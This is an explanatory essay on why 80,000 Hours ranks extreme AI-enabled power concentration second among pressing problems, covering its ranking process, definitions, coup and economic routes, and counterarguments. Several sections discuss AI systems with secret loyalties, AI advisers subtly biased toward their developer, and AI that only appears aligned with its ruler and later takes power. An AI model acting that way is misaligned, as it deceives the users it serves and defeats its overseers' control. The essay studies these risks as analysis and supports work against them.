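# 80,000 Hours' case for ranking extreme AI-enabled power concentration as a top problem

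## What 80,000 Hours ranked, and how it ranks problems

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people choose careers in which they can do a lot of good. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes articles, a podcast and videos, runs a job board and advises people one to one. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to *80,000 Hours*, its entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours had 50 staff at the start of 2026, according to its *Half-year update*.

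Much of this advice is based on a public list of the world's most pressing problems. In June 2025 the organisation added the danger that a few people could use AI to take control of the future, and placed it near the top. The entry is now called "extreme power concentration" and ranks second, behind "power-seeking AI systems", the danger that AI systems with goals at odds with human interests could seize power for themselves.

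80,000 Hours uses "pressing" to describe the problems where one additional person can have the greatest impact, given the effort society already makes. A problem can therefore rank highly without being the most likely catastrophe or the worst one.

80,000 Hours added the entry while it was shifting its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It decided on the shift in April 2025 because, according to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and people can still influence the laws and norms around it. AI risk had topped the organisation's list since 2016, so the shift mostly changed where staff time went. Some readers objected, including one who wanted a separate organisation for AGI and the old, broader careers guide kept under its own name.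 Staff replied that the real decision was about the staff and website they already had, and that the site did not convey the urgency they felt.

As of May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) named extreme concentration of power, power-seeking AI and AI-enabled biological risks as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would switch focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. But it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, which makes such a switch harder. When it ranks power concentration above factory farming or global health, it is comparing recent work with research it expects to go out of date.

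### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The organisation compares problems by three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that their product is the quantity a career-changer cares about, the good that one more person would do:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

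The first bracket is scale, or how much better the world would be if the problem went away. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking what fraction of the remaining problem doubling the direct effort on it would solve. The third is neglectedness, or the percentage by which one more person increases the number working on the problem. That increase is 1% if 100 people already work on it and 0.01% if 10,000 do. When the three brackets are multiplied, the middle quantities cancel.

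Because problems differ by factors of thousands, the framework adds logarithmic scores, in which two extra points represent a tenfold difference. For example, a hypothetical problem would score 28 if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 10% (16 points for scale), doubling the effort would solve 1% of it (4 points), and 100 people work on it full time (8 points). Multiplying directly gives 10% × 1% ÷ 100, or a 0.001% reduction in risk per person, which is the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a score of 28. The organisation warns that such figures are extremely approximate and that its benchmarks for scale are partly out of date. It has not published scores of this kind for power concentration.

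The framework tends to favour narrowly defined problems over broad ones, and 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. This matters here because the entry's neglectedness rating counts only work on AI-driven power concentration, leaving out nearly all of the extensive work that governments, courts, academics and campaigners already do to keep power in check. The framework permits this, provided that the solvability estimate is lowered when indirect effort already addresses much of the problem, since doubling the small direct effort will then solve less of it. 80,000 Hours makes no such adjustment in its article on power concentration, and treats solvability as mostly unknown because so few people have tried anything. The EA Forum essay *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that 80,000 Hours gave neglectedness too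 much weight with little justification.

### Who decides the order

80,000 Hours ranks problems by judgement rather than by calculating the list from the formula. Its *Research process and principles* describes the current procedure. The organisation surveys subject experts and generalist advisers "who share our values", and a "point person" gathers views from inside and outside 80,000 Hours and settles its position. There is "no formula" for combining the views, and the website director makes the final editorial call.

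A fuller account of the ranking process dates from before the turn to AGI. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a reader named Vasco asked whether the order came from adding up personal rankings and, if so, whose and with what weights. Arden Koehler, then website director and point person for the list, replied that she surveyed staff and advisers for their rankings, discussed them with colleagues and combined them herself, without a vote, so her own views could be expected to have "an outsized influence". She started from the previous list and often changed the order before anyone had rewritten the article behind an entry.

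Koehler also confirmed that the organisation does not publish the surveys. She said it had dropped the numerical scores shown on older versions of the site because the rough calculations behind them did not drive the staff's views, and because the numbers suggested more precision than anyone had. Vasco suggested combining the rankings by a formal method, as forecasting groups do, to see whether the result differed, or scoring problems on the factors that did drive the staff's views. Koehler was unsure that this deserved priority in a team with two researchers, and expected new scores to mislead in the same way. Another commenter pointed out that the six advisers named on the website all had close ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Koehler answered that many advisers go unlisted, and that the usual obstacle to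 consulting more subject experts was finding credible ones who had time.

Her point about false precision is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. 80,000 Hours could publish how widely its advisers' rankings differ without calculating any scores, and readers would know whether second place reflects broad agreement or one person's call. The current process page repeats the rule about the point person almost word for word. It does not mention that there is no vote or that the old list is used as a starting point, although Vasco had asked for those details to be on the site.

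80,000 Hours takes advice on this ranking from a small circle. It names two organisations as examples: Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also its biggest funder, and Forethought, a research nonprofit that MacAskill set up. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the full article on extreme power concentration, works at Forethought. In describing its research process, 80,000 Hours admits that its advisers' shared worldview could be a source of bias, and that it would struggle to notice if that worldview were deeply mistaken. Agreement between the article and the ranking is therefore weak evidence that either is right, though none of this shows that the ranking is wrong.

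### How the entry reached second place

The subject first appeared on the list as "risks of stable totalitarianism", meaning a totalitarian regime that could last indefinitely. It was listed among the "emerging challenges", below the main problems. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short article about people using AI to seize control of governments, armies or economies. According to its first footnote, the article draws largely on one paper about AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar.

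80,000 Hours announced the promotion on 26 June 2025 in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). It chose the new framing to focus on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent, which involve using AI to concentrate power, and to include cases where a small group gains dangerous control without running a traditional totalitarian state. It said it did not know how likely or how severe power grabs would be. It also said the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, or might add little if the world dealt with the other problems on the list.

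A full article, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), then replaced the short one. The narrated version dates the update to December 2025, but 80,000 Hours' online archive lists it under October. The full article broadens the subject from power grabs, which are acts, to power concentration as an outcome. Hadshar argues that economic forces and the erosion of public understanding could help produce that outcome, as could deliberate seizure.

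80,000 Hours had already ranked the problem second when it published the December article, which explains and extends that earlier judgement. A September 2025 copy of the site's menu shows "AI-enabled power grabs" in second place. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the numbered list in January, with extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Copies of the menu from June and July 2026 show the same order, and in September the article still carried the label "highest priority". The entry kept its place while its definition widened, which fits Koehler's description of rankings that change before the articles do.

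80,000 Hours ranks extreme AI-enabled power concentration second, but it is "pretty sure" that its exact ordering is wrong in at least some ways. It says four beliefs shape the ranking most: AGI may come soon and transform the world, existential risks deserve priority, all future generations matter, and people should work on a problem even when it is very uncertain what would help. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the permanent loss of civilisation's potential, through either extinction or the lock-in of a worse future. Power concentration qualifies mainly because it could lock in a worse future. According to 80,000 Hours, a reader who rejects all four beliefs should move factory farming and global health up the list. A reader who expects transformative AGI by 2030 but cares only about people alive today would plausibly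 still put AI and biological risks first. 80,000 Hours makes that last claim about AI risks as a group, and does not say where power concentration would then rank among them.

### What counts as extreme power concentration

Hadshar considers power extremely concentrated only when a small number of people, helped by AI, "make all of the important decisions about the future". In her introduction, she adds that these people would face no effective oversight. When she announced the article, she asked readers to treat it as an interim overview, not an authoritative or consensus view, because researchers disagree even about what counts as AI-enabled power concentration.

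Ordinary inequality falls well short of that bar. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* opens by noting that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet many separate governments, companies and electorates still have a say. No country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of it.

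AI-enabled power concentration differs from AI takeover in that humans, rather than AI systems, end up in charge. Hadshar grants that the line is blurred and that many scenarios would involve some of both. She focuses on human power partly because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors, and partly because 80,000 Hours already has articles on AI takeover.

Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, overlaps more with extreme power concentration. Unlike extreme power concentration, it can end with no human in charge. Extreme power concentration can also happen suddenly, through a deliberate seizure of power. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment separately, among its "emerging priorities".

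Extreme power concentration, as Hadshar defines it, differs from stable totalitarianism. A benevolent clique that made every important decision but left everyone's private life alone would meet the definition without being totalitarian, while a totalitarian government confined to one country would not meet it.

Stead and Hobbs offer a rival definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, with three conditions: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition requires less control than Hadshar's, since the rulers need not decide everything, but it also requires permanence, which Hadshar treats as a probable consequence. 80,000 Hours judges scale chiefly by the effect on future generations, so the entry's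 high rating depends on permanence even though its definition does not require it.

If officers used AI-controlled weapons to overthrow one country's government, Hadshar says that would not by itself count as extreme power concentration, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of the important decisions. It could be a step toward it, especially in the United States or China, where a coup combined with a lead in AI might result in world dominance. Stead and Hobbs would probably exclude it too, because they mean global disempowerment, and no country contains a majority of the world's people.

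It is less clear whether rule by a few thousand people would count as extreme power concentration. Hadshar gives no number, and her wording ranges from "a small number of people" to "a handful of individuals". Researchers disagree about whether to include such cases. A few thousand rulers would still leave more than 99.999% of humanity without a say, so her concern about political disempowerment would fully apply. But several thousand people can disagree, form factions and restrain one another, so her worries about unchecked power and a narrow range of values would apply less. Stead and Hobbs partly avoid this problem by referring to "actors", which can include a whole company or state. For Hadshar, a company that came to dominate the world economy would qualify only if a few individuals controlled the company.

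Another case is a ruler who depends on AI advisers. Hadshar's introduction suggests that whoever chooses the AI systems' goals holds the power. If the advisers faithfully pursue what the ruler wants, this is human power concentration, even if the ruler understands little of their work. If they steer the ruler towards goals of their own, it is an AI takeover with a human figurehead. If they secretly serve the executives of the company that built them, it is human power concentration, but the executives hold the power. This test is clear in principle but may be hard to apply, because all three cases could look the same from outside, and possibly to the ruler as well.

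## How AI could concentrate power in a few hands

80,000 Hours' first premise is that advanced AI could leave power in far fewer hands than today. It argues that automation would first give a small number of people most of the ability to get things done. Those people could then use that ability to gain political power by seizing institutions, growing rich enough to bypass them, or weakening everyone else's understanding of what is happening.

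### What automation would change

Most adults can work and can refuse to, which gives them some leverage over employers and governments. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI systems did the same work better and more cheaply, much of that money would go to whoever owned the systems. When earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, people moved to others, but they would have nowhere to move if AI could do almost everything. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that wages might rise instead, at least for a time, if the economy came to depend on a few tasks that only humans could do.

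Automation would also let leaders do without human helpers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that what they are doing is at least tolerable, but they would not have to persuade obedient AI systems.

In a March 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar adds that AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills, and organisations stop working well beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of a model. Power would not become more concentrated if everyone gained equally from this, but Hadshar expects the rich and the leading developers to gain most, because they can afford more computing power and use the best models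 first. She says that if AI stopped improving at that point, she would worry only about moderate concentration, within the historical range.

One developer might pull far ahead of the others through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained in an April 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that a small lead might be enough, because whoever automates AI research first gets a speed boost that the runner-up still lacks. Even a lead that stays the same length can matter more as research speeds up. For example, if one company is three months ahead and automated research then runs ten times as fast for everyone, those three months would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

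Davidson also thinks the market might favour a single developer. Building a frontier model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and rival models are similar. Economists associate such conditions with natural monopoly, where one firm ends up supplying everyone. That outcome is disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes who will gain from automation as a hard question that depends on conditions in many markets. It cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's paper *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*.

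### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours uses an invented story to show how these advantages might become political power. In the story, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Rivals, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government responds by merging American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

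By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. The models run on Apex technology and are subtly biased towards Apex, as are many of the AI advisers that citizens consult about the merger. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated, and the executives steer every major decision without having staged a coup.

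This story includes all three routes: hidden control of an institution, a government that depends on AI revenue, and a public that cannot get an unbiased account. Growth matters too, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output today and would produce half if its output tripled while everyone else's stayed the same. But the story also depends on a political choice, because Apex gains its position when the government puts all AI development under one council.

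### Power grabs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the paper behind the short April 2025 article on power grabs, notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. It describes three ways AI that outperformed top human experts would weaken that dependence.

First, leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. This could happen without a plot. In one of the paper's examples, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

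A second danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly serves one person or group. The authors compare such a system to a human spy. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, because AI systems that do the research could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including systems that a government or army later adopts. Davidson said on the podcast in 2025 that this was not yet a real risk, because the models of the time were not capable enough to keep up the deception under extensive testing. Detection methods should also improve. 80,000 Hours thinks the practical obstacle may be that outside auditors can't examine the systems properly, or lack AI good enough to do it.

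Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Davidson estimates that a company might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level system. An executive who diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of at least a million skilled people planning how to gain power.

Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though few took place in mature democracies. Some needed very small forces, such as the 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981 that 80,000 Hours cites. A small group can succeed if the rest of the army believes the outcome is already decided, so an AI-enabled coup would not require a fully automated military. These cases are weaker evidence about countries such as the United States, where Davidson says soldiers' commitment to democracy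 would stop a plot before it started. He argues that AI systems need not share that commitment unless someone builds it in.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that armies adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that they can move fast under pressure, as the Manhattan Project showed. She said a long delay followed by a rush would worry her more than steady adoption, because the army would have no habit of vetting AI carefully. She also pointed out that a head of state could fill the government with personally loyal AI even if no single company were ahead, because several competing companies could sell the systems.

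Competition between developers helps more against a plot inside one company. Davidson notes that if one developer's AI systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, a rival's systems probably would not be and could refuse to join in.

### Economic forces

Wealth could weaken democracy without anyone seizing control. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and educated people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would have more reason to please the companies. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts some oil-rich states.

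On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar compared Norway, a democracy that gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, with the Gulf states at about 70% and Equatorial Guinea at about 90%. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, which would be encouraging for other democracies. But the reason may instead be that it depended less on oil. Democracies would then lack similar protection with AI, since she expects nearly all revenue to come from it eventually. Comparing so few countries can't show which explanation is right, because Norway differs from the others in both its institutions and its dependence on oil.

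Qureshi pointed out that retired and unemployed people keep the vote although they produce little. Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to take the vote away, and she expects some redistribution of AI wealth. She imagines elections in which biased AI systems help parties choose their candidates and the candidates compete to offer the best handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. People who live on handouts cannot strike, so they would have little means of objecting. But if AI takes over office work first, manual workers could become more valuable and gain leverage for a while, which Hadshar sees as a chance to strengthen institutions.

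The more extreme possibility is outgrowing the world, in which one country or company grows faster than everyone else until it holds nearly all economic resources. As an illustration, if one actor produced half of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would rise by a factor of about 1.26 (1.30 ÷ 1.03) each year. It would produce 76% of world output after five years, 91% after ten and 99% after about twenty.

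In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson gives a reason why growth rates might diverge. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He then works through several obstacles:

- The rest of the world could trade among itself and grow as one large economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States might get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share from 25% to about 70%.
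- No country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade would be costly at first, especially for computer chips.
- Other countries could copy the leader's technology. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and new technologies would spread with the sales.
- Members of a winning coalition might fear that some of them would later do the same to the others.

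Copying makes a large difference in this illustration. If copying let the rest of the world grow by 20% a year instead of 3%, the leader would need about 57 years to reach 99%.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance of countries, or a small group that had already staged a coup, might make that effort. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company would succeed. It might have to double its physical capital every month, going from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion within nine months, before rivals caught up. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though he later found faster growth more plausible.

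A country might make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the first country to capture much of the rest would have an enormous advantage. It is unclear whether others could still claim their share.

A reader of *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post announcing the article, said the article had missed the most important economic argument, which Dai (2019) makes in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Dai argues that the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than a company grows and eventually limits its size. Copies of one AI system could coordinate at little cost, so a single enterprise could take over much more of the economy.

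Hadshar admitted that she had not considered this argument when she wrote the article, but she doubted it. She said a variety of specialised systems might outperform copies of one system, and a uniform enterprise might lose creativity or fail everywhere at once. Even if the argument were right, she said, a country could come to dominate others this way only if it also had much better AI than they did. Her answer is good on dominance between countries but less convincing on concentration within one, where a single enterprise run by a few people could absorb most of the economy even if every other country had a similar enterprise.

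### Epistemic interference

In the third route, most people become less able to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. Some of this could be deliberate, such as lobbying campaigns tailored to each legislator. Some could be unplanned. Developers might keep their capabilities secret for security reasons, change might happen too fast for people to understand, and AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because nobody checked the training for bias.

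Epistemic interference is the least developed part of the argument. Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile* that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how it could happen, how much it would matter or how to stop it. She still thinks it might be very important, since people who can no longer make sense of events will struggle to resist the other two routes.

Qureshi cited a study that found most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many assume. Hadshar agreed that AI might improve public understanding overall. But she expects people to rely increasingly on AI to filter information, and the powerful to have much better tools than everyone else. She also thinks the public may matter less than smaller groups that hold power to account, such as journalists and judges. So evidence about ordinary news readers is not enough to dismiss the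 worry, although the case for it still consists mostly of plausible stories.

### Why people might fail to stop it

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful now, so they have reason to prevent it. Qureshi called this her main remaining doubt. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gave two main reasons why people might still fail. Events might move too fast for institutions built for human speed. People also might not notice in time, because secret deals and unequal access to AI would make a permanent shift in power look like ordinary corruption.

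Hadshar adds that wars, unemployment and arguments about AI rights would compete for attention, and that AI might create so much wealth that potential opponents would accept a share of it. Companies and governments already race for an advantage in AI, even though the race may leave all of them worse off. The race shows that a shared interest does not guarantee cooperation, but not that people would stay passive once they saw they were about to lose power for good. Hadshar concedes that they would then fight hard.

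Hadshar's view of the slower routes also depends on how fast she expects change to be. She and Davidson agree that power grabs, wealth and public understanding all matter, but she puts more weight than he does on the last two because they do not require a large intelligence explosion, and the erosion of public understanding may need time to have much effect. Slower change also gives institutions more time to respond, and Hadshar accepts that they would probably cope if change continued at its present pace. But she expects a pace between that and an intelligence explosion, fast enough to confuse people and slow enough for influence to build up. She also says that the economic effects may take so long to unfold that they deserve somewhat less attention now.

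### Whether power would stay distributed by default

80,000 Hours lists several reasons AI might not concentrate power in a few hands. AI might not become powerful enough, or automated research might speed up progress only a little. Existing laws and institutions might be enough to share the gains and prevent abuse. People who fear that AI won't obey them might hesitate to deploy it widely or use it in a coup.

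The article's dates leave plenty of time for such adjustments. They come from an older survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of human labour only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording.

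Newer forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The survey also covered physical work, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the difference is still large.

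These forecasts change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. The November revision rests mainly on one new piece of evidence.

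That evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI,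 and she thinks it already has.

This weakens the hope that automated research will make little difference. It is weaker evidence that one developer will pull ahead, because rivals may be speeding up too. The leading developers' best public models were nearly level in late 2026, and the cost of a given level of performance was falling fast. Businesses can also choose between suppliers, although the choice is limited. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

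But public models do not reliably show who is ahead, because laboratories keep stronger ones for internal use. Cheaper AI spreads capabilities that used to be at the frontier, but it also lets the leader run more copies of its newest system. Outsiders cannot easily measure the gap. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted details that might help other developers.

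If the leading companies stay level with each other, the single dominant developer that Davidson fears becomes less likely. Hadshar answers that a group of executives or officials from several organisations could still end up making the important decisions together. But the group would have to keep agreeing, and any member who fell out with the others would have their own powerful AI.

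## How bad it would be, and how it compares with AI takeover

The second premise is that extreme power concentration would do enormous and lasting harm. 80,000 Hours first appeals to common sense, arguing that handing the future to a handful of people seems clearly wrong and that most people would strongly oppose it. It puts "a fair bit of weight" on this intuition. It also gives more specific arguments, but calls the reasoning behind them "more brittle".

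In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that common sense and aesthetics move her most, and that she dislikes the feel of a universe with one dominant actor. She calls this "very woolly". The intuition counts for something because so many people share it, but they formed it in a world where unchecked rulers have often been brutal, so it may be the argument about tyranny in another form. It also doesn't show how bad the loss would be compared with human extinction, which anyone ranking the two risks needs to know.

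### Tyranny and lost futures

A democratic government needs the support of a large part of the population, which usually stops small groups of extremists from using the state for mass murder. The Khmer Rouge faced no such check, and murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours sees two ways AI could lead to something similar. The first, which applies mainly to power grabs, is that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and some may want to cause harm. The second is that power could corrupt rulers who began with good intentions, however they gained it, because they would face no consequences for breaking their promises.

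Even a decent ruler could leave the world much worse than it might have been. Almost everyone would lose their say in politics, which many philosophers consider an injustice in itself. Fewer values and ways of life would survive. There might be less moral reflection, and the rulers could make their own blind spots permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians might have done with theirs. 80,000 Hours is least sure that moral reflection would decline, since a ruler who wanted to find out what is right might reflect more than a competitive world would.

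Such a ruler might still do it badly. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a dictator surrounded by people too dependent on the dictator to disagree. It suggests that sharing power among tens or hundreds of people would bring most of the benefit of being challenged by equals, if they came from different camps and talked to each other.

### Why it might last

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, because people stopped cooperating or because another country intervened. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent all three. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Even if several powers survived, AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and one state could use threats to make the others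 commit to recognising its regime forever.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gives an example of how needing people's cooperation limits rulers. After one military coup in Ghana, so many parts of society were dissatisfied that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. The officers needed those people to keep the country running, but a regime with good enough AI could replace them.

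The argument requires almost complete automation, because a regime that needs engineers and soldiers can lose their support. It also requires AI systems that stay loyal. Davidson points out that if a ruler's AI systems only seemed to share the ruler's aims, they would eventually take power themselves. Permanent human rule is therefore possible only if someone has solved the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

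### A benevolent ruler

If a ruler could guarantee everyone a rich and happy life forever, whether anything was still wrong would depend partly on why political voice matters.

Billions of people would live comfortably but have no say in how their societies developed or what humanity did with the rest of the universe. If having a say matters in itself, they would lose something important. 80,000 Hours does not say how large this loss would be compared with the gain in welfare, and people who value both could reasonably disagree.

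80,000 Hours accepts that if political voice matters only as protection, for example against tyranny, people would no longer need it under a ruler who could permanently guarantee high welfare. But real people could not be sure of such a guarantee, because they would depend on the ruler's goodwill and could do nothing if the ruler changed, made a terrible mistake or chose a bad successor. Voice would still be valuable as insurance, and more so the more likely rulers are to behave badly. Anyone who values variety for its own sake would also still object to the loss of other ways of life.

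### How secure rulers might behave

80,000 Hours considers three reasons why life under such rulers might be tolerable, but does not find them particularly compelling. First, AI could create so much wealth that ordinary people would live better than the richest people do today. Second, rulers who could not lose power would have little reason to silence or torture opponents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Third, the people who ended up in charge might be unusually competent, or might have taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

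Seth Herd makes a much stronger version of the case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than any human. Herd argues that past rulers caused most suffering because they were greedy, badly informed or afraid of losing power. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would get honest advice, would not need anyone's labour and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people would become better in such conditions. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and of a very bad one at 1–10%.

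Readers of Herd's debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it were less confident. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, one commenter argued that moral progress often comes from hardship and that comfort breeds complacency. The commenter doubted that a three-year-old who got whatever they asked for and never faced a challenge would grow into a good person. Another objection was that an AI adviser could lead the ruler towards Scientology as easily as towards concern for everyone's welfare. Herd replied that the ruler would not have to improve morally, because most people wish others more good than harm and would only need to tell the AI to make life better.

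Nobody has ever held power that secure, so there is no direct evidence either way. But Herd's own figures support the premise that the stakes are high. A 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome is a large risk if nobody can reverse it, and Herd recommends one-person rule only as possibly the least bad option.

### Moral trade

A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* is more optimistic still. They argue that people's selfish wants are soon satisfied, so their altruistic wishes would matter much more on the scale of stars and galaxies. Moral trade would then prevent the worst outcomes. In a moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care little about for something they care about more. For example, someone who cared about preventing suffering would need to offer little to get the agreement of people who were indifferent to it. The commenter considers this argument decisive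 even if humanity is extremely careless.

But under extreme power concentration, billions of people would have nothing the rulers needed, so they could not trade for protection and would have to hope that the rulers were somewhat altruistic. Some harmful wants are also hard to satisfy, since a sadist or a fanatic might always want more.

Forethought uses a simple model to estimate how many powerful people moral trade needs. Most people in the model want a good life in this part of the universe and do not care about distant galaxies. A few altruists want to use those galaxies to do as much good as possible, and a few rivals want them for something incompatible. Since nobody else is bidding, the two groups divide the galaxies between them:

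share of the possible value achieved = altruists ÷ (altruists + rivals)

If 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, ten randomly chosen rulers would achieve about 0.1% of the possible value on average, because the group would probably contain neither. The average would rise to about 9% with a thousand rulers and about 43% with ten thousand, then level off at 50%.

The result depends heavily on how common altruists are, and Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. If one in four people were altruists, even a group of ten rulers would probably include one, but a clique that had seized power would be much less varied than a random sample. Based on its models, Forethought's best guess is that 10,000 to a million powerful people would be ideal, partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to destroy everything.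 So moral trade gives some reassurance if wealth becomes concentrated among many thousands of people, but very little if a small group stages a coup.

### Racing, war and weapons

Concentrating power might also reduce other risks. A company or government with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, great powers could not fight each other if only one remained, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* expands on the last point. Advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and the cost of training an AI system falls quickly, so the number of people who could build such weapons might keep growing.

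80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce these dangers without putting one group in charge. The struggle to become that group could also be dangerous, because rivals who stood to lose everything would take bigger risks. Some measures, such as alignment audits, help with both problems. These audits examine AI systems for hidden goals, which makes it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with the next system's goals. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether power concentration would increase or reduce the other AI risks overall.

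In a debate with Herd about the weapons, cousin_it argues that defences improve along with them, and that a few overlords are a much more certain danger than a weapon nobody can stop. Herd answers that defence would have to win in every kind of conflict, since one failure could be enough. Another commenter suggests a compromise based on how companies sell AI today, with broad access but no help with building weapons. More democratic bodies would set the restrictions, and the system would be much harder for any company or head of state to seize.

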